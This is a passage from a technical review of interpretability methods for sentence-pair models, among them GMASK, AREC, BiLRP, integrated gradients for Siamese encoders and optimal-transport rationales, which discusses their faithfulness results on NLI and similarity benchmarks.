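To capture such connections, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, proposed GMASK. (They are not the group that built ESIM.) GMASK sorts the words of both sentences into groups and keeps or hides each group as a whole. For each word $w$, it learns the probability $\phi_w(g)$ that the word belongs to group $g$, and for each group the probability $\psi(g)$ that this is the group to keep. During training, it repeatedly draws a group for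 every word and one group to keep, sets the vectors of all other words to zero and runs the model. It adjusts the probabilities to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(y, \tilde y) - \gamma_1 (H_1 + H_2) + \gamma_2 H(G)$$

The first term is small when the output $\tilde y$ for the kept words agrees with the original prediction $y$. $H_1$ and $H_2$ are entropies that measure how evenly each sentence's words are spread over the groups. Including them means groups tend to contain words from both sentences. $H(G)$ is small when one or a few groups hold most of the importance. Chen and colleagues set $\gamma_1$ to 10 and $\gamma_2$ to 1.

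A word's final score is its average importance over the groups:

$$\theta_w = \sum_{g} \phi_w(g)\, \psi(g)$$

Suppose two groups have importance 0.8 and 0.2. If "guitar" belongs to the more important group with probability 0.9, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. "Banjo" scores 0.68 if its probability is 0.8, and "man" scores 0.26 if its probability is 0.1. In the actual example, GMASK placed "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" in the important groups and "man" and "a" in the unimportant ones.

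The averaging turns the groups back into one score per word. These scores don't show which words go together, and Chen and colleagues used only the scores in their tests. The groups themselves also link words only loosely, because the objective spreads the words evenly and so forces unrelated words to share groups.

Chen and colleagues measured faithfulness with AOPC, the average comprehensiveness score when the top one to ten words are removed, so higher is better. They compared GMASK with LIME and three other methods. L2X trains a separate network to select informative words, IBA adds noise to the word vectors to find which information the prediction depends on, and the third learns masks for single words. Quora and QQP are two versions of the Quora question-pair dataset, and MRPC contains pairs of longer sentences labelled as paraphrases or not.

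| Model | Dataset | LIME | Best other baseline | GMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | e-SNLI | 0.286 | 0.354 (IBA) | 0.361 |
| Decomposable attention | Quora | 0.120 | 0.140 (single-word masks) | 0.142 |
| Decomposable attention | QQP | 0.079 | 0.104 (IBA) | 0.095 |
| Decomposable attention | MRPC | 0.064 | 0.109 (IBA) | 0.091 |
| BERT | e-SNLI | 0.221 | 0.310 (L2X) | 0.319 |
| BERT | Quora | 0.153 | 0.232 (single-word masks) | 0.309 |
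| BERT | QQP | 0.110 | 0.144 (IBA) | 0.181 |
| BERT | MRPC | 0.062 | 0.130 (single-word masks) | 0.200 |

GMASK did clearly better than the baselines for BERT on the three paraphrase datasets. For the decomposable model, it did worse than IBA on QQP and MRPC and only slightly better than the baselines on the other two datasets. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT tends to rely on correlations between words. None of their baselines used attention, although the decomposable model computes an alignment between the sentences for every prediction. Their results therefore can't show whether grouping words is better than reading the attention map.

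In a test of sufficiency, BERT received only GMASK's top four words and kept its prediction in about 80% of cases on every dataset except MRPC. The decomposable model kept its prediction on MRPC with almost any words. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's low accuracy, arguing that wrong predictions are easy to reproduce. A simpler reason would be that the model gives nearly every MRPC pair the same label, in which case the test can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

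Chen and colleagues grouped words partly because the number of steps needed to score every word pair grows with the square of the number of words. But GMASK was still slow. On e-SNLI, it took 11 seconds per sentence pair for the decomposable model, compared with 20 for LIME, and 43 seconds for BERT, compared with 13 for LIME and 0.6 for single-word masks. Two sentences of 10 words have only 100 cross-sentence word pairs, so not having to score each one saves little time unless the texts are much longer.

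### Tagging words by their role

Words can matter for different reasons. A word in the hypothesis may repeat something in the premise, add something new or contradict it. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Kim, Jang and Allan (2020), in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, trained a BERT model to give every word a separate score for each of these roles:

- **Match:** the premise supports the word's meaning, or the word is the part of the premise that provides the support.
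- **Mismatch:** the word is in the hypothesis, and its meaning doesn't follow from the premise.
- **Conflict:** the word is critical to a contradiction.

For example, "about sports" is a mismatch if the premise says only that someone enjoyed talking to you.

The training needs no human highlights. For each sentence pair, the system creates 20 shortened versions by deleting a random run of consecutive words. It then looks for the deletion that most lowers the probability of the label that goes with a tag, namely entailment for match, neutral for mismatch and contradiction for conflict. With $f_t$ for that label's probability, $x$ for the original pair, $x'$ for the shortened one and $d$ for the number of deleted words, a deletion scores

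$$f_t(x) - f_t(x') - \max\big(0,\; 0.1\,(d - 3)\big)$$

Deleting five words to lower the probability by 0.60 scores 0.40, while deleting one word to lower it by 0.50 scores 0.50, so the shorter deletion ranks higher. If the best score is at least 0.3, the tagger learns to tag the deleted words. The tagger and the NLI classifier share all of BERT's layers. The classifier's accuracy on MultiNLI was 84.5%, practically the same as the 84.4% of an ordinary classifier.

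Kim and colleagues had annotators tag words in 2,100 MultiNLI pairs. The table shows how often the highest-scoring word had a given tag.

| Method | Conflict | Match | Mismatch | Model runs per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 29% | 59% | 54% | – |
| Leave-one-out | 60% | 95% | 65% | 40 |
| LIME | 64% | 91% | 74% | 5,000 |
| Size of the gradient | 71% | 81% | 80% | 1 |
| Massachusetts tagger | 75% | 97% | 82% | 1 |

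The tagger did best and needs only one run of the model per pair, because it does the deletions during training. Over the whole ranking, the gradient was slightly better for conflict, with a mean average precision of 0.733 against 0.723. This comparison does not include attention. Kim and colleagues compare their tagger with attention on e-SNLI, but they took the attention scores from an earlier LSTM, so the difference may come from BERT.

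The tagger learns to predict the effects of deletions rather than measuring them directly. Kim and colleagues also trained a separate BERT model on the same deletion results, without training it on NLI. Its top-ranked word was right as often as the tagger's for match, but only 63% of the time for conflict. Much of what the tags show for match can therefore be learned without access to the classifier's internal state, and agreement with annotators doesn't establish that the tags reflect what the classifier used.

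Deletion tests provide more direct evidence. On 2,000 contradiction pairs, removing the words with the highest conflict scores lowered the classifier's accuracy much faster than removing those chosen by LIME, leave-one-out or gradients. The tagger has an advantage here because the test closely resembles its training procedure. The tags also don't show which words conflict with each other. If a sentence pair contains two conflicts, all four words get the same tag.

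### Searching for a few sufficient alignments

AREC, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in their paper on alignment rationales, masks the links between words instead of the words themselves. It looks for a small set of word or phrase pairs that is enough to preserve the model's prediction.

In one example, the premise is "Passengers in a rusty yellow car driving down the street" and the hypothesis is "People walk through a store". BERT predicts contradiction, and AREC's alignment rationale links "Passengers" with "People", "car driving" with "walk through" and "street" with "store".

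The search uses a mask $Z$ with one cell per word pair, set to 1 to keep an alignment and 0 to remove it. AREC multiplies both sets of co-attention weights by this mask, cell by cell, and runs the rest of the model as usual. It doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. For BERT, it applies the same mask to the cross-sentence blocks of all 144 attention matrices. The best mask minimises

$$\lambda_0 L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

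The three terms measure different properties of the mask:

- **Fidelity ($L_0$):** the distance between the model's three label scores with and without the mask. This is stricter than requiring the same label, which many different masks could satisfy.
- **Compactness ($L_1$):** the number of alignments kept.
- **Contiguity ($L_2$):** the number of two-by-two windows in which exactly three cells are 1. A solid rectangle never produces such a window, so this term encourages links between whole phrases.

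For a 14-word premise and an 8-word hypothesis, the mask has 112 cells and about $5 \times 10^{33}$ possible settings, too many to try. AREC therefore replaces each cell with a random variable that can take any value from 0 to 1, and adjusts its distribution by gradient descent. With $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, a cell's value is

$$\hat z = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{0.2}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,\hat z - 0.1)\big)$$

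The second step stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the cell is often exactly 0 or 1. With $\alpha = 1$, each of these values occurs 38% of the time. Raising $\alpha$ makes 1 more likely. AREC learns a separate $\alpha$ for every cell and finally sets the cell to the more probable of 0 and 1.

Two of the loss weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, also change during the search, while $\lambda_0$ stays at 1. Both equal 0.15 times the share of sampled masks that preserve the predicted label, so the loss favors removing alignments less strongly when more masks change the prediction.

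The rationale covers only the alignments. In the decomposable model and ESIM, each word's own vector still reaches the comparison step even when all of its alignments are removed. In BERT, the start marker can still collect information from both sentences. A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis mentions sleep could therefore keep its prediction with an almost empty mask. That would be a useful warning that the model didn't need the alignments, but the rationale wouldn't show that it relied on the mention of sleep.

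### Attention compared with the alternatives

Jiang and colleagues tested AREC and several other ways of scoring word pairs, including raw co-attention, on models trained on SNLI. They used the SNLI test set and two harder ones, HANS and BNLI. In BNLI, the two sentences differ by a single word or phrase.

Their main measure of faithfulness is the area over the reservation curve (AORC). To compute it, they kept the top-ranked share of the co-attention weights, set the rest to zero, and added up the resulting changes in the label scores over a range of shares. A lower AORC means a more faithful ranking. They also counted how many word pairs each ranking must keep to come within 0.1 of AREC's fidelity.

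| Model | Test set | AORC, raw attention | AORC, AREC | AORC, LIME | AORC, gradient | Word pairs kept, raw attention | Word pairs kept, AREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.42 | 42% | 6% |
| Decomposable attention | BNLI | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 31% | 7% |
| Decomposable attention | HANS | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.76 | 23% | 6% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 2.84 | 9% | 5% |
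| ESIM | BNLI | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 15% | 11% |
| ESIM | HANS | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.29 | 5.15 | 14% | 12% |
| BERT | SNLI | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1.77 | 28% | 6% |
| BERT | BNLI | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 4.63 | 27% | 8% |
| BERT | HANS | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 3.59 | 30% | 9% |

Raw attention did surprisingly well on AORC. It beat AREC in four of the nine settings, including all three with ESIM, and beat the other baselines in nearly every case. The exceptions were LIME and leave-one-out, which did slightly better for BERT on BNLI, and DiffMask, which did better for the decomposable model on SNLI. DiffMask trains a network on many examples to predict which alignments to keep.

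Jiang and colleagues' results show that attention did well on sentence pairs. They regard this as support for Vashishth and colleagues' claim that attention is more faithful for sentence pairs than for single texts, but they tested no single texts, so their results don't establish that difference.

Attention did much worse than AREC as a compact explanation. On an average SNLI pair, the decomposable model's attention map needed about 48 of its 112 cells to match the fidelity AREC reached with 7. BERT's needed about 31, compared with 7 for AREC. Only in ESIM were the few darkest cells nearly enough, with about 10 compared with AREC's 5. The dark cells may include the alignments the model needs, but a reader can't tell them from the many dark cells it doesn't need.

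Two postgraduate students in computer science rated 300 SNLI explanations from 1 to 5 for how easily they could read them and follow the model's decision. AREC scored 4.07 for the decomposable model, 4.03 for ESIM and 3.98 for BERT. Raw attention scored 2.70, 3.75 and 2.19, and gradients scored below 1.7 for every model. DiffMask was almost as readable as AREC for the decomposable model (3.98) and ESIM (3.92), but its masks changed the label scores several times as much, so a very readable explanation may not be sufficient for the prediction.

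The poor results for gradients conflict with the case for attention saliency, which also ranks word pairs by a gradient. The two gradient scores may differ, so the results don't directly refute attention saliency. But it would probably have trouble with this test, because a ranking by saliency could remove the pairs that the model aligns most firmly, even if the prediction depended on them.

Gradients did better when Kim and colleagues compared them with human tags, beating LIME on conflict and mismatch. That test measured agreement with people on single words, so gradients may still be a poor guide to which alignments a prediction depends on.

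### Does the test favour attention?

AORC masks the attention weights, which may give attention an advantage. Let $p_{ij}$ be the weight that premise word $i$ puts on hypothesis word $j$, with vector $b_j$. Masking changes the premise word's soft counterpart from $\beta_i$ to $\beta_i'$, and the difference is

$$\beta_i - \beta_i' = \sum_{j:\, z_{ij} = 0} p_{ij}\, b_j$$

The length of this difference is at most the total weight removed times the length of the longest word vector. Keeping the cells with the largest weights minimizes the weight removed. Attention therefore gets some credit for preserving the counterparts, whether or not the prediction depends on what the words mean.

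Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a more general version of this objection in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They argue that a masking test is itself a way of scoring words, so comparing an explanation with its results measures how similar the two methods are, not how faithful the explanation is. All five people who developed AREC co-wrote the paper, which lists AREC among the works that use such tests.

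They demonstrated the problem using a BERT model that classifies film-review sentences. They compared three methods. Leave-one-out deletes words, Marg replaces them with likely alternatives, and HEDGE replaces the surrounding words with padding tokens. The table gives the AOPC scores for three versions of the test.

| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads unimportant words |
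|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scored highest on the test that most resembled it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare explanation methods.

Resemblance can't fully explain attention's good results, though. Leave-one-out applied to word pairs is also close to the reservation test, but attention had the lower AORC in eight of the nine settings. A likely reason is that leave-one-out measures the effect of one alignment while all the others are present, whereas the reservation test removes most of them together. The results are reasonable evidence that the largest weights contribute much to preserving the output of the co-attention step. They are weaker evidence about the input words, especially in ESIM and BERT, where the vectors already mix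 information from different positions.

The comparison also favours AREC in some ways, because AREC directly optimises fidelity, compactness and contiguity. Jiang and colleagues admit this and argue that the measures are still reasonable by definition. AREC selects few word pairs partly because it optimises for compactness, but its results still prove that a small sufficient set exists and that ranking pairs by attention doesn't find it.

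Hase and colleagues' objection to deleting words also applies here. When most cells are zero, many words have a soft counterpart close to a zero vector, which the later layers rarely or never received in training. AREC may therefore select some alignments because they keep the network's inputs normal, not because they contain the reason for the label.

### Correct labels with poor alignments

Jiang and colleagues also used AREC to find out whether models get their answers from sensible alignments. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is well suited to this because McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built it, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), to detect three shortcuts that work for most pairs in ordinary NLI datasets.

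| Shortcut | Assumption | Pair for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

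McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. They expected models to learn the shortcuts because MultiNLI contains 2,158 training pairs that support lexical overlap and only 261 that contradict it. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including the decomposable attention model, ESIM and BERT, labelled nearly all of the entailed pairs correctly. On the non-entailed pairs, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT's accuracy was 0% on the pairs with swapped subject and object.

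High accuracy on the entailed pairs therefore doesn't show that a model can draw the inference. Jiang and colleagues asked two judges whether they agreed with the decision process in AREC's rationales for 300 HANS pairs. For BNLI, they checked whether the rationale contained the word or phrase pair that distinguishes the two sentences.

| Pairs | Measure | Decomposable attention | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
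| HANS, entailed | Accuracy | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| HANS, entailed | Rationales the judges accepted | 42% | 91% | 94% |
| HANS, not entailed | Accuracy | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| HANS, not entailed | Rationales the judges accepted | 9% | 24% | 27% |
| BNLI | Accuracy | 49% | 67% | 95% |
| BNLI | Rationales with the decisive pair | 67% | 83% | 90% |

On the entailed HANS pairs, the three models are almost equally accurate, but the judges accepted fewer than half of the decomposable model's rationales. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this model usually makes the right prediction with the wrong alignments.

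Some of these rationales may be better described as incomplete than wrong. In the published example, the premise is "The professor in front of the bankers saw the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The professor saw the lawyer". The rationale links "professor" with "professor" and "lawyer" with "lawyer", but it leaves out "saw". The judges were to reject such a rationale even if a person could guess the label from it. AREC removes every alignment that the model can do without, so the omission suggests that the model could predict the label without the verb. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't mean that the model aligned the verb with something else.

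On BNLI, the decomposable model's rationale contained the decisive word pair in 67% of cases, but the model predicted the correct label in only 49%. So in at least 18% of cases, the model used the right alignment and still got the label wrong. These errors must arise after the alignment, for instance in how the model compares the two words.

Jiang and colleagues infer that finding the right alignments is closely related to accuracy. The order of the three models on BNLI fits this, but their e-SNLI results fit less well. On contradiction pairs, ESIM's rationales agreed less with the human highlights than the decomposable model's (F1 of 45 versus 54), although ESIM was more accurate on SNLI.

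### Restricting alignments by role

In the rationales for HANS, all three models tended to align identical words regardless of their role in the sentence, which suggests a cause for the errors. For "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", a model linked "president" with "president" and "doctor" with "doctor". It wrongly predicted entailment, even though the president gives the advice in the first sentence and receives it in the second.

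To test a remedy, Jiang and colleagues used a separate program to label semantic roles (who did what to whom). Without retraining the models, they masked the co-attention weights so that verbs could align only with identical verbs, and phrases only with phrases in the same role. "The president" in the premise could now align only with "The doctor" in the hypothesis. The table gives the accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs before and after masking.

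| Shortcut | Decomposable attention | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 3% → 88% | 0% → 99% | 43% → 96% |
| Subsequence | 2% → 26% | 0% → 32% | 3% → 29% |
| Constituent | 3% → 3% | 4% → 5% | 4% → 0% |

On the entailed pairs, accuracy stayed above 93% for every model and shortcut, so the masks didn't simply make the models predict entailment less often. Over all of HANS, accuracy rose from 50% to 67% for the decomposable model, from 50% to 71% for ESIM and from 58% to 70% for BERT.

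This is strong evidence that the alignments affect the predictions, because Jiang and colleagues changed nothing else in the models. It supports AREC's faithfulness only indirectly, although they consider it proof. AREC helped them notice that the models match identical words, but an ordinary attention map might also have shown this, and the masks came from the role-labelling program, not from AREC's rationales.

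The masks didn't help with the constituent shortcut, because the error there doesn't come from the alignment. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", it is correct to align "artist" with "artist" and "slept" with "slept". The inference fails because of "If", which has no counterpart in the hypothesis.

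## Scoring word pairs directly and building models around few alignments

Scores for single words can't show which words depend on each other. In the invented guitar and banjo example, LIME gave the words the same weights whether the model needed both of them or counted each one separately. A score for the pair can tell the two models apart. It compares the model's output $f$ in four situations:

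$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The result, called the interaction, is what the two words do together beyond the sum of what each does alone.

| Model | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Adds the words up | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
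| Needs either word | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.80 |

For the model that needs both words, leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0.80. The scores add up to 1.60, although removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.80. In the last row, the premise repeats information, as in "man runs and jogs outside". Leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero, but the negative interaction reveals the overlap.

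For a 14-word premise and an 8-word hypothesis, measuring all 112 cross-sentence pairs takes 135 runs of the model: one with the full text, 22 with one word missing and 112 with two missing. That is practical for a single prediction, but the result depends on how words are removed. The interaction may differ depending on whether a word is deleted, replaced with a mask token or has its vector set to zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score single features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method makes assumptions of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

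### Splitting a similarity score into word pairs

Pair scores especially suit Siamese encoders, which may have no attention between the two sentences. Similarity is usually the dot product or cosine of the two sentence vectors. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) points out that this multiplication rules out explanations that score one word at a time, because a word in the first sentence can affect the similarity only through something in the second.

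Suppose an encoder simply added up fixed word vectors, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for one sentence and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the other. The similarity would then be

$$(a_1 + a_2)^\top (b_1 + b_2) = a_1^\top b_1 + a_1^\top b_2 + a_2^\top b_1 + a_2^\top b_2$$

The score has one term for each word pair and none for single words, so the four terms explain it completely.

Some retrieval models keep this structure on purpose. ColBERT stores a vector for every token, finds the best match in the passage for each token of the query, and adds up the matches:

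$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \sum_i \max_j\; q_i^\top c_j$$

Here $q_i$ and $c_j$ are the token vectors of the query and the passage. Each query token is linked to exactly one passage token, and the similarities of the linked pairs add up to the score. But Opitz and colleagues warn that aligning these context-dependent vectors is not the same as aligning the input words. One has to trace the score through the encoder to relate it to the input words.

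### Relevance propagation and BiLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each unit $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to it. With $q_{jk}$ for the contribution of unit $j$ to unit $k$, the relevance of unit $j$ is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{i} q_{ik}}\, R_k$$

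If a unit has a relevance of 0.60 and two units below contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 0.40 and 0.20.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this to pairs of inputs. Propagating relevance for every pair of units would be far too expensive, but they proved that one can get the same result by running LRP separately for each element of the two output vectors and multiplying the results. Their method, BiLRP, computes

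$$R_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i^{(m)}\, R_j'^{(m)}$$

where $h$ is the length of the output vectors, $R_i^{(m)}$ is the relevance of word $i$ of the first sentence for element $m$ of its vector, and $R_j'^{(m)}$ is the same for word $j$ of the second sentence.

In this invented example, the sentences are "dogs run" and "animals move", and the vectors have two elements:

| Word | Relevance for element 1 | Relevance for element 2 |
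|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| run | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| animals | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| move | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The pair "dogs" and "animals" scores 0.5 × 0.6 + (−0.1) × 0.1 = 0.29. "Run" and "move" score 0.26, "run" and "animals" 0.22, and "dogs" and "move" 0.05. The total is 0.82, which is the dot product of the sentence vectors (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.6). In a network of simple rectifying units, the scores add up exactly to the similarity if there are no bias terms (constants added at each unit). Otherwise, part of the similarity comes from the biases and can't be assigned to any word.

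Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP mainly for images. To test it, they trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, which it did almost perfectly, and compared the explanations with the actual matches. BiLRP's explanations were closer to the matches than those of the three baselines. The test assumes that a network that gives the right answers also reaches them in the intended way. Eberle and colleagues state this assumption, which is one of those that Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to state openly.

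In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) applied BiLRP to sentence encoders. They fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences share, so the pairs of identical nouns could serve as the expected explanation. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with these pairs. Multiplying the final token vectors directly gave 0.67, because it linked all identical words, not only nouns. A method based on unmodified second derivatives gave 0.62.

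In a second test, on ordinary similarity models, they built up each sentence from its highest-scoring words and measured how quickly the partial sentence's vector approached the full sentence's. BiLRP did best across models and datasets. But this test required adding up the pair scores for each word, so the result supports BiLRP's ranking of words more than its scoring of the links between them.

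The transformer version simplifies by treating the attention weights as constants, so it traces what flows through the weights but ignores each word's effect on the weights themselves. In a Siamese encoder, this leaves out part of each word's influence on its own sentence. In the SNLI model of Vashishth and colleagues, the hypothesis reaches the classifier only through the attention weights, so the same rule would give every hypothesis word a relevance of zero.

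BiLRP is also slow because it needs a backward pass through the network for every element of both vectors. With 768 elements per vector, that makes 1,536 passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes per sentence pair on one graphics processor.

### Integrated gradients for two sentences

The gradient at the input alone can be a poor measure of a word's whole contribution. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative reference input to the actual input, then multiply that average by the difference between the two inputs. For the function $f(x) = x^2$, with a reference of 0 and an input of 1, the gradient at the input is 2, but the average along the path is 1, which equals the change in $f$. With several inputs, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, a property called completeness.

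Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derived a version for sentence pairs. With $a$ and $b$ for the two sentences and $r_a$ and $r_b$ for their references, it rests on the equation

$$f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b) = \sum_{i,j} (a - r_a)_i \,(J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\, (b - r_b)_j$$

The left side is the interaction from the guitar example, with whole sentences in place of words. On the right is one term for every pair of input elements, and adding up the terms that belong to the same two tokens gives a token-by-token matrix. $J_a$ and $J_b$ are the integrated Jacobians. Each contains the derivatives of the sentence vector's elements $e_k$ with respect to the input elements, averaged over $N$ points $x_n$ on the path:

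$$(J_a)_{ki} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial e_k(x_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each reference is a sequence of padding tokens as long as its sentence. To make the matrix add up to the similarity itself, Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's vector from every sentence vector. The reference then has a similarity of zero with everything, and the last three terms on the left disappear.

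This changes the model, which then needs fine-tuning. In the 2023 version, which also replaced the cosine with a dot product during training, the best adjusted encoder scored 1.7 points lower than its ordinary counterpart on correlation with human similarity ratings. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) showed in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* that the method also works with the cosine, which reduced the gap to 0.3 points (87.5 against 87.8).

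They also tried the method on encoders without the adjustment, where the reference terms do not disappear. The similarity between the two references is about 1, so for a sentence pair with a similarity of 0.6, the matrix adds up to roughly 1.6, and there is no way to tell which cells contain the surplus. To measure the effect, they compared the matrices of an adjusted and an unadjusted encoder with the same training. For similarities above 0.75, the rank correlation in layer 11 was 0.81. For similarities above 0.5, it was 0.60 in layer 10 and 0.40 in layer 9. The largest scores agreed better than the full rankings, and agreement was worst for dissimilar sentences. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the two models.

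Attributing the score to earlier layers takes more computation. Layer 9 took 50 steps to reach an average error of 0.005, but layer 7 took 1,000, and for the earlier layers of the same model the error had not started to converge after 2,500. Möller and colleagues therefore mostly explain the similarity in terms of vectors deep inside the encoder. As they acknowledge, these vectors represent a token's context as well as the token, so a high score for "coffee" and "coffee" in layer 9 could partly or wholly reflect the words' contexts, as could a dark cell in a late attention map.

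In 2023, Möller and colleagues called the scores "provably correct" because they add up to the prediction. This is a useful check that attention weights lack, but it tests only the total. A matrix with the whole similarity in its first cell would also pass. The way the total is divided depends on the reference and the path, so a different reference could change it. Möller and colleagues say that the scores show which pairs are relevant, "but not why".

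The method would be harder to apply to a cross-encoder. The four-term difference holds for any model with two inputs, but the split into two separate Jacobians relies on the dot product between independent encoders. In a cross-encoder, the effect of one sentence depends on the other at every layer, so the method would need derivatives for every combination of points on the two paths, or 2,500 combinations if each path has 50 steps. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Möller, Tilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to CLIP models, which also have two separate encoders.

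### Which word pairs drive similarity

Both methods highlight nouns and verbs. Vasileiou and Eberle added up BiLRP's scores over 1,379 test pairs from the Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark. In SBERT, a BERT encoder trained for similarity, the pairs with the largest totals were two nouns, a noun and the separator, and a noun and a verb. In an encoder that averages BERT's token vectors without such training, the pair with the largest total was the two separators, which can't be a good reason for calling sentences similar. This encoder's similarity scores had a correlation of only 47.3 with human ratings, compared with 84.7 for SBERT. Because totals favor frequent kinds of words, nouns may rank high partly because there are so many of them.

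On biomedical sentences, SBERT's top word pairs included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer". Matching identical words works when the sentences are similar. All the models were less accurate on dissimilar sentence pairs, which may share vocabulary and differ in a negation.

The integrated-gradient studies looked at such cases directly. In one published matrix, the encoder sensibly links "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, but this result is not typical. Möller and colleagues compared 87 sentences containing "not" with the same sentences without it. The word should lower the similarity, but its total score was negative in only about 9% of cases for the adjusted encoder and 16% for the off-the-shelf one. Opposite adjectives, as in "This house is pretty" and "This house is ugly", scored lower than synonyms but seldom below zero. A positive link in a sentence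 encoder therefore does not mean that two words agree in meaning.

The encoders also favour certain words regardless of context. The off-the-shelf encoder gave "A puppy was born in X" and "How many hurricanes occur in X each year?" a similarity above 0.3 when X was Auckland or Cambodia but 0.13 when it was the USA. In nearly 150,000 pairs of Quora questions, words such as "anger" and "vocabulary" consistently scored high when they appeared in both questions.

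In the 2023 study by Möller and colleagues, a few word pairs didn't reliably account for most of a similarity score. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because large positive and negative scores often cancel. They had to include at least 78% of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. This doesn't conflict with AREC's small rationales, because AREC ran the model again with the other alignments removed, while Möller and colleagues only added up scores from the intact model.

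### Choosing a few links by optimal transport

No short explanation can be faithful to a model that uses dozens of word pairs, so some researchers build models that can use only a few. Jiang and colleagues objected that this sparsity reduces accuracy, which is why AREC explains models that are already trained.

Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, replaced attention with optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. Here the places are the words or sentences of the two texts, and the cost $C_{ij}$ of a link is typically the cosine distance between their vectors. The model looks for the amounts $P_{ij}$ that minimise the total cost

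$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, P_{ij}$$

while every item in the first text sends out a fixed amount and every item in the second receives one. A softmax makes every weight positive, but this problem always has a solution with at most $n + m - 1$ links for texts of $n$ and $m$ items. For 14 and 8 words, that is 21 links out of 112.

To reduce the number of links further, Swanson and colleagues add dummy items that words can link to without penalty. Suppose they want exactly 4 links between a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8. They add 10 dummies to the hypothesis and 4 to the premise, so both sides have 18 items, and require a one-to-one assignment. The assignment with the lowest total penalty links ten premise words and four hypothesis words to dummies, which leaves four words on each side to link with each other.

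In an invented example, a model compares "man runs outside" with "man sleeps". The distance between word vectors is 0.1 for the two occurrences of "man", 0.4 for "runs" and "sleeps", 0.7 for "outside" and "sleeps", and 0.9 for every other pair. When two links are allowed, linking "man" with "man" and "runs" with "sleeps" gives the smallest total distance, 0.5. With only one link, the model keeps "man" with "man" and leaves out the conflict between "runs" and "sleeps". It would link the conflicting words instead only if training moved their vectors closer together than the two vectors for "man".

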